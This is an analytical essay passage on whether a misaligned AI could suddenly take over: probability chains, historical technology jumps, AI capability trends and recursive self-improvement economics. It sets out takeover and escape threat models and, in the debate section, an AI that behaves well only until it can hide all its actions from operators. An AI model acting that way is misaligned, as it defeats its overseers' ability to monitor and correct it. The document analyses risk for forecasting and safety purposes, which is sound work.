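The chance that none of these prevents catastrophe is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8$, or 2.6%. This estimate covers catastrophe from misaligned AI in general, whether or not a single actor dominates.

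Yudkowsky lists three ways in which such estimates go wrong. People don't adjust the probability of later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable.

The best-known example is a 2015 article by the American forecaster Nate Silver on Donald Trump's "six stages of doom". Silver gave Trump roughly an even chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, and so about a 2% chance of winning it, but Trump won. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance of clearing each later one is better than even. The reviewer accepts this but thinks AI is different. He says that even if people build AI agents and the agents turn out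 misaligned, that would come nowhere near guaranteeing that everyone dies.

Giving each step a middling probability makes a scenario look less likely the more steps it is divided into. At 70% a step, four steps give 24%, eight give 6% and twelve give just over 1%, even though the scenario itself is the same.

Multiplying probabilities across many steps can also make a disaster look likely, so sceptics aren't the only people who can make this error. Harms imagines someone who divides survival by year and assumes a 99% chance of getting through each of the next hundred years without AI killing everyone. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 37%, so the modest-sounding annual figure implies that AI will probably kill everyone within the century.

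Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid in itself, since the formula holds for any set of events. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method in a reply to Yudkowsky about an estimate of whether cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. The person who made the estimate wanted the answer to be yes and set a threshold for signing up before building the model, but the result fell below it. The post argues that listing the steps forces people to think them through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect things to go more smoothly than they do.

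The warning does apply to the invented figures for single-actor takeover, which all lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Someone with good evidence about AI research might put rapid progress at 0.95, or a lasting lead at 0.1, which would change the answer a great deal. It helps to use few steps, to imagine seriously that each one has happened before estimating the next, and to compare the product with a direct guess at the overall probability. If the two are far apart, at least one needs more thought.

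### Adding up the routes

Sotala's main concern is that people overlook other routes. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that things could go wrong in several ways, any one of which could be enough for a disaster. An AI might become powerful because there is a great deal of spare hardware, because it thinks much faster than humans do, or because it improves its own design. Many AIs might advance together. An AI might be outstanding at one dangerous thing, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, but otherwise unimpressive. People might also hand over power to AI gradually.

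The AI's owners might also let it loose themselves, for profit or because they trust it, so it would not have to escape from a guarded laboratory. A company might officially treat an AI as an adviser but never dare to ignore it, because its advice has always been right.

The total probability depends on how much these routes overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, counts four routes to a decisive advantage and notes that they aren't mutually exclusive. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one happens would be $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 18.5%. If they all depended on the same breakthrough and always happened together, it would be only 5%. Adding the four figures gives 20%, which would be right only if no two could happen together.

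*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes to an event makes it look far too likely, just as slightly underestimating each of many required steps makes it look too unlikely. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance and somebody guesses 4% for each, the total comes to 40% instead of 10%. The post also says that people rarely calculate the total. Instead, they call the case "disjunctive" and leave the reader with an impression of high risk. Sotala's summary is open to this criticism because it gives no probabilities for its routes.

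It also matters where the routes lead. Sotala sketches four scenarios:

| Scenario | One AI in control? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI improves itself, escapes and strikes | Yes | Yes |
| A strategy AI guides Google to world dominance | Yes | No |
| People hand over decisions to many AIs until they depend on them | No | No |
| Many weak AIs rebel early, each fearing that a stronger one will act first | No | Partly |

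Only the first is the classic picture, so Sotala's argument raises the probability of some kind of AI catastrophe more than the probability of a single-actor takeover, and it raises the probability of a sudden takeover very little. The argument is most useful for estimating the individual steps in the four-step chain. For example, someone estimating whether a lead would give an actor control should count persuasion, cyberattacks and new weapons together instead of considering only one.

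### What a small chance justifies

Even a good estimate of the probability wouldn't settle how much to prepare, because that also depends on how much we could lose. Suppose a sudden takeover has a 4% chance and would destroy everything we value, a loss we score as 100, while a less severe disruption has a 50% chance and a loss of 5. Multiplying each probability by the loss gives an expected loss of 4 for the takeover and 2.5 for the disruption, so the takeover is the bigger concern even though it will probably never happen.

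Priorities also depend on how much preparation can reduce each risk. If a million dollars would cut the takeover risk by a twentieth, it would save 0.2. If the same money would cut the disruption risk by a quarter, it would save about 0.6, so reducing that risk should come first. People who agree on the probabilities and the stakes can therefore still disagree about what to do.

Hanson accepts part of this reasoning. In the interview with AI Impacts, he says attention to future scenarios should be "roughly proportional to probability, except with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He thinks some people should always be working on AI risk, if only to judge whether it is time for more. He says a dozen might be enough, or a hundred if the work also produced new ideas in fields such as decision theory. He also accepts that foom would justify an early start, because if it could come at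 any time without warning, people could only influence it beforehand.

But he thinks that a low probability of foom greatly reduces the value of working on the problem early, because people who wait will know more about the systems and have more resources. He compares early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war. That comparison depended on his belief that advanced AI was very far away. He said that the time to build a field is shortly before it is needed, so his case for waiting gets weaker as AI gets closer, even for someone who shares his doubts about foom.

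Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, treats a small probability as a reason to act. He calls it "totally fucking insane" to run a risk of 2.6%, his own estimate, says his readers are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash, and urges many of them to look for jobs in alignment.

The other 97.4%, or 96% in the doubter's version of the four-step chain, still includes possible disasters, because an AI might try to take over and fail. Sotala suggests that an AI that expected a stronger rival might act early despite poor odds, and that a failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

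There might also be no takeover attempt. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Reasons to doubt a sudden takeover don't count against an accumulative catastrophe. They don't make one likely either, because a coherent account of gradual collapse also shows only that it is possible.

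## Does technology, and AI in particular, advance in jumps?

A sudden jump in AI would make it easier for one project to get far ahead of all the others. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, writes that a small group or an AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seems less likely. The plausibility of a takeover therefore depends partly on how often technologies advance in jumps, and on whether AI is likely to do so.

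### Christiano's argument

Christiano expects a soft takeoff because, when many people are trying to build something, someone will usually build a slightly worse version first. So before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have one that is a little less intelligent.

He then argues that the lesser AI would already be enormously valuable. It would speed up economic growth and strengthen armies almost as much as the better one would. The best AI would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had transformed.

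Profitable AI also attracts investment. Companies search hard for improvements, so they tend to find the easy ones soon after these become available. A big jump requires a big gain that everyone has missed. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its managers had overlooked something obvious for years.

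Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, so the feedback loop should start weak and get stronger. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The argument is weakest when a slightly worse version is useless or when few people are looking for improvements. A bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river carries no traffic, while a computer that runs 5% slower does nearly everything the faster one does. Christiano's conclusion depends on AI being more like the computer than the bridge.

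### Are innovations lumpy?

Hanson expects many small improvements because he claims that innovation is rarely "lumpy". Progress is lumpy if it comes in a few big pieces and smooth if it comes in many small ones. If improvements arrive at random, a field that averages 100 small improvements a year will get between 80 and 120 in about 95% of years, while a field that averages one big improvement a year will get none in 37% of years and at least two in 26%. A project that makes the next discovery can pull well ahead of its rivals in the second field, but no single discovery makes much difference in the first.

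In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson cites research on innovation in support of this, and adds that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, isn't unusually lumpy in any field. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says that unusually lumpy citations in recent machine-learning research could change his mind. This test is useful because people can run it in advance, but citations are a rough measure of what AI can do, and a discovery that a company keeps secret gets none.

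Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still. But AI developers are trying to build something that improves abilities across the board, so the past rarity of such technologies is weak evidence about AI. The rarity of very lumpy advances and of long-kept secrets is a better reason to doubt that one project will suddenly dominate.

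### Counting jumps in history

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected suspected cases, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and chose a measure for each, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. They then estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new record.

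Following Grace's definition, they measured each jump in years of past progress. For a trend that rises in a straight line,

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t$$

where $x_0$ is the previous value, $x_1$ the new one, $r$ the earlier rate of progress per year and $t$ the number of years between them. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers did the same calculation with logarithms.

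They counted jumps of at least ten years, and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly broke with the earlier trend. A new record in a short or noisy series can look centuries early only because the earlier trend is unclear.

| What the researchers found | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
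| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 |
| Large and robust jumps | 14 |
| Separate events that caused those 14 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one large and robust jump | 12 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 degrees above absolute zero.

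Some of these jumps weren't very useful. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but her owners never filled her holds and ran her at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace found many more jumps in features of products, such as size, than in anything close to their purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. We should expect this if Christiano is right that competition removes easy gains from the things people care about most. But the researchers sorted the trends loosely, and only six trends measured how well a product did its main job, so the pattern is only suggestive.

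Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes became faster every year, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The first that could, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liners. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. An AI that works a hundred times faster than a person but can't finish a long project alone is in a similar position. Its speed would suddenly start to matter once it became reliable enough to finish.

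Ballistic missiles crossed a similar threshold. They are unpowered for most of the flight, so a missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and any that did was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this. People can therefore foresee a jump in one measure from smooth trends in others, if they know which trends to watch.

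Progress also tended to be faster after the jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a pause until the old trend catches up.

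### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would produce the same blast as a kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2, and in 1945 it leapt to about 4,500. At the old pace it took a thousand years to quadruple, so a further 2,250-fold improvement would have taken

$$1000 \times \frac{\ln 2250}{\ln 4} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years.}$$

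With more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

People often attribute the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass of material and so can't happen at a small scale. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests a simpler cause. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and nothing releases an amount in between, so improving TNT would never have brought chemists close to the power of a nuclear bomb.

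The first atomic bombs brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if we include the cost of the factories. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same blast. The TNT and ammonium nitrate figures leave out the casings, fuses and labour in ordinary bombs, so they understate the cost of conventional weapons. But even a generous correction wouldn't show a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress.

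Both sides can therefore cite the bomb. Those who expect continuity in what people get for their money can point to its cost, while those who worry about sudden shifts in power can point out that it allowed one aircraft to destroy a city. The bomb shows that large gaps between methods sometimes exist, but to expect a similar jump in AI, we need a reason to think that general intelligence is as far from today's methods as nuclear energy is from chemical energy.

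### What selection does to the count

AI Impacts found jumps in 32% of the cases it studied, but its researchers describe that figure as a loose upper limit on the share of technologies that jump, because they looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 trends contain a clear jump. If people suggest all 20 to the researchers because jumps are memorable, along with 42 that turn out to be smooth, the study will find jumps in 32% of its cases when the true figure is 2%.

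Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no particular interest in jumps. After reading about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity and 12 (24%) had a big one. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 of the 50, or about 10% after rounding up.

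His sample is fairer, but his measurements are more subjective because he mostly judged each technology by reading its Wikipedia entry. He admits that someone with an interest in jumps may see too many of them. He then raised his estimate for AI to about 30%, but says he had no principled way of doing so.

Even a reliable base rate would need another adjustment, because a takeover scenario needs the jump to come at around the time AI reaches human ability. Sempere estimates that technologies that do jump have about a 1% chance of jumping in a given year, which gives just under 10% over a decade. If we don't know whether AI is one of them, his average of about 0.1% a year gives only 1% over a decade. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has seen no convincing argument for going above the very low base rate, but considers the question open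 because many thinkers disagree.

The size of a jump also depends on which past trend it is measured against. AI Impacts credited the Great Eastern with a jump of about 400 years because it expected ships to grow at a steady percentage rate. But the largest warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that curve would have given a jump of only 11 to 13 years. AI forecasters have to make the same choice whenever growth is speeding up.

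### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky thinks the question should be judged by the evolution of human intelligence, which seems to have arrived in a jump, rather than by the history of technology. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains in most respects, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. As Astral Codex Ten describes the argument, a chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has about four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to humans dominating it.

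The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. Seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history, counted from the field's beginnings in 1955, is one year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and there is no reason the two histories should run at the same relative speed. But the comparison illustrates how little warning there might be if AI went through a similar transition.

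Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't favouring technological or scientific ability in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better engineers could go unused for millions of years. When such changes began to help human ancestors survive, their technological and scientific abilities improved quickly. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful from the start, so they probably won't leave such large and easy improvements unused.

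In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky accepts that direct effort will change the path of AI progress, but not that it will make the path smooth. Natural selection enabled humans to master a vast range of new subjects by adding relatively few genes to an ape. This suggests to him that a small design change can sometimes open up many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might stumble on such a change too. He thinks Christiano gives a reason why the human case might not apply, then treats smooth progress as the default without showing that the underlying technology behaves that way.

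The disagreement depends on whether companies are already optimising for whatever makes intelligence general. They train AI on things they can measure, such as passing a coding test or satisfying a customer. Christiano's reply is strong if general ability grows out of many such skills, but if it depends on something that none of their tests reward, companies could fail to optimise for it, just as natural selection did. Astral Codex Ten gives the human example only limited weight. That seems right, since it is a single case and nobody knows which changes in the human brain mattered most.

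### Smooth curves with sudden effects

Yudkowsky's broader objection in the 2021 debate is that a slightly worse technology often has far less effect. About an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, there was a pile of uranium that was nearly big enough, but it produced little power. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky also asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

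His most worrying example is an AI that might hide its actions from its operators. An AI that can conceal 95% of its actions has a reason to behave well, because it would probably get caught if it misbehaved. Once it can conceal everything, it no longer has that reason. So its behaviour might change suddenly even if its ability to hide improves gradually.

Gradual improvement can produce such thresholds when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Someone who needs the whole task done would see the AI go from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though its accuracy on single steps rose by less than five percentage points.

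Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which contained few new ideas but broke the trend in how well computers played. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* attributes that jump to a sudden increase in spending. If so, it fits Christiano's account, because such jumps should get rarer once an industry is spending heavily. The commenter estimated that when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret trillion-dollar project would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. Budgets are now much larger, which leaves less room for such a jump.

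Yudkowsky says he is showing that a step in Christiano's reasoning is invalid, and he succeeds, because smooth progress in the technology doesn't guarantee smooth progress in its effects. But he doesn't show how often smooth technical progress has abrupt effects, and his own forecast is hard to test in advance. He expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI suddenly kills everyone, so years of ordinary growth would not count against his forecast. He has made the same complaint about Hanson, asking what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

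### What the AI record shows

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no large jump in either. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in labelling images, and that trend was very short. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out. But two trends in narrow tasks are weak evidence about general-purpose systems.

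*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is more relevant. It examines four measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second is an index of mathematical ability, and the third is an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The fourth is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

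The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. This is a better test than choosing whichever curve fits best afterwards, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly.

Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, had accelerated since 2023. The best forecasts for those three came from fitting one straight line to older models and another to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure already means exponential growth, and an acceleration means faster-than-exponential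 growth.

The result has two important limits. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't determine how fast progress will be from here. And the three measures that accelerated are based largely on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have focused much of their training. WeirdML, which didn't show this acceleration, allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on. The difference fits Christiano's view that progress follows effort, but WeirdML had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

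Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like a more abrupt break. Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index, partly from private tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic compared growth before and after a break in the trend. If the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it comes at the later Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The estimates differ so much because there are very few models after either date.

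We can also measure the departure as AI Impacts would, in years of progress at the earlier rate. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of 8 points in two months. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months early. The gain is striking for one model, but four months is a thirtieth of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research, not to help from AI. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the older trend, but it came out only nine days later, so it is weak evidence of whether the faster pace would last.

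The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year in the first period and 16 in the second. Growth so far has been mostly smooth, with small steps, and has become faster. But the ten-year threshold may be too strict for a field that changes this quickly, because even a one-year jump could put a project well ahead of its rivals.

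### Time to react

According to Bergal (2019), Hanson infers that if AI progress isn't lumpy, we shouldn't expect big changes without a lot of warning. That doesn't follow if progress is what *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls "continuous, but fast".

Suppose people become alarmed when AI reaches a tenth of some dangerous level of capability, and capability keeps doubling at a steady rate. They then have $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, doubling times left before AI reaches the dangerous level.

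| Capability doubles every | Warning time |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 7 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 13 months |
| 1 month | 3.3 months |

All four cases are perfectly smooth, but only the first clearly leaves a government time to pass a law and enforce it.

The calculation also assumes that people recognise the warning. Yudkowsky points out that Covid spread in smooth and fairly predictable waves, yet governments responded with far less urgency than he thought it called for. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. An increase from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while an increase from 66 to 200 transforms society. Researchers who later found the right measure would see a constant growth rate, but this wouldn't have helped anyone at the time.

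How smooth progress seems also depends on who is watching. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* asks whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their designs over generations, but the Aztecs saw only the result. The same could happen with an AI company that keeps its best systems private. If its systems doubled in capability every month but it released a new one only every six months, its staff would see steady growth, while everyone else would see each release be 64 times as capable as the last.

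## How much does AI speed up its own development?

AI capability could keep doubling at a steady rate, or each doubling could come sooner than the last. Which of these happens depends on how much of the research AI does, and on how much progress additional research brings once the easy discoveries have been made.

### The feedback loop as an equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

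$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software. If $A$ doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

$R$ is research effort, and $\lambda$ describes how much discovery speeds up when effort increases. With $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. These terms make the equation a testable version of Bostrom's formula.

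Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If research effort stays the same and $\beta$ is positive, growth slows as $A$ rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate becomes $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which increases over time only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. So the loop accelerates if

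$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This $r$ is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes $2^{-\beta(r-1)}$ times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a first doubling that takes six months, the results are:

| $r$ | Five doublings take | Ten doublings take | The tenth alone takes |
|---|---|---|---|
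| 1.2 | 26 months | 45 months | 3.2 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 35 months | 84 months | 11.2 months |

At $r = 1.2$ the equation gives infinite software efficiency after about 90 months, so growth must hit some limit before then. But the explosive case reaches five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, only nine months before the fading one. Someone with noisy data could watch for two years without knowing which case they were in.

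An $r$ below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, because automation could also suddenly increase research effort. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early formal treatment of this subject. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the scenario he now studies at Forethought, a research organisation. He thinks the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI might number only in the "double digits". A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

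As an invented example, suppose that automation multiplies research effort by a thousand overnight. With $r = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.4, so progress becomes about 16 times as fast ($1000^{0.4}$). Software efficiency would double ten times, a roughly thousandfold gain, in a little over five months instead of seven years. Each doubling would take longer than the last, so the burst would eventually fade, but only after that gain.

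### What holds the loop back

The burst is so fast partly because the calculation leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%. A million AI researchers sharing the same machines would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

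We can add this to the equation. Let $\alpha$ be the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1% and everything else, including the number of computers, stays the same. In the simple version $\alpha$ is 1. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and better software only increases the amount of thinking, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The loop then accelerates only if

$$\text{loop strength} = r \times \alpha > 1$$

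With $\alpha = 0.5$, $r$ has to exceed 2, so even the explosive case in the table would fade. The loop is weaker still if more thinking can't replace experiments. Suppose a researcher spends a week designing an experiment and then waits a week for the result. An AI that designs it instantly only doubles the pace, unless it also learns more from each experiment or uses quicker ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments, and they describe it as inconclusive.

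Computing power for training may be a limit too, because some software improvements only help in large models. In an extreme version, capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the level of software and $T$ is training compute. Better software then helps until $A$ catches up with $T$, after which capability stays at $T^2$ until the developer adds more training compute. Past software improvements have helped large models more, which supports this view. But developers were making their models larger anyway, so they had reason to look for methods that worked well at that size. They might find different methods if computing power stopped growing.

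Data could also run short. Filtering the text that models learn from seems to give a one-off gain. Developers can produce more of the practice tasks used in later training, and AI might help design them, but good tasks are hardest to make where nobody can easily check the answer.

Some of the remaining work needs people. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to buy a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. It also warns against being confident about what AI can't do, since designing algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

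Uneven progress like this can produce a brief growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $2 million to $1.1 million, a 1.8-fold gain. If AI then makes the same process a thousand times cheaper, the total gain is still just under twofold. The spurt continues only if AI also starts improving the other process.

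Other feedback loops could ease these shortages. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from a loop in which AI designs better chips. Better AI also earns more money, which is already paying for more computers and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than software alone. These loops can also meet local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

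An acceleration could also be limited to the abilities that AI research needs, such as writing code and optimising algorithms. AI could then get better at improving AI at an ever faster rate, while its skill at running a business or commanding an army improved much more slowly. This matters because a single actor would need more than good software engineering to take over.

### How strong is the loop today?

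Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by splitting the loop into three parts.

One estimate of the returns to research is about 1. Software efficiency had been tripling each year while the numbers of researchers and chips grew at about the same rate, so a given percentage increase in research produced a similar percentage increase in efficiency.

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of software efficiency. If $r$ is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so every extra point must make research about 15% more productive.

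The last part is how much each point raises productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that were right, each point would raise productivity by about 9%. Loop strength would then be 9% divided by 15%, or a little under 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

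The conclusion is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But they also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year once we count every stage of development. Putting that into the same calculation raises $r$ to about 2.1 and changes the answer:

| Software efficiency grows each year | Loop strength if AI makes research 4 times as productive | If it makes research twice as productive |
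|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

On the published figures, the loop could already be self-sustaining, but only if both of the higher estimates are correct. The strength of the loop is also changing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years probably understates how much the next few points will help. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

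Full automation of AI research isn't enough to produce the intelligence explosion that Good thought certain. If loop strength were below 1, AI could do everything that human researchers do and still make slower and slower progress. A loop could also become self-sustaining before full automation, if each new model gave the people working with it enough extra help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

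The most detailed outside evidence about a single company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes much of the assessment, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and software efficiency, figures for spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff.

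METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

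The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Outsiders who track only public releases can therefore miss part of both an acceleration and a company's lead.

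METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI use, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff said that AI helped mainly as an assistant. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

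Staff estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

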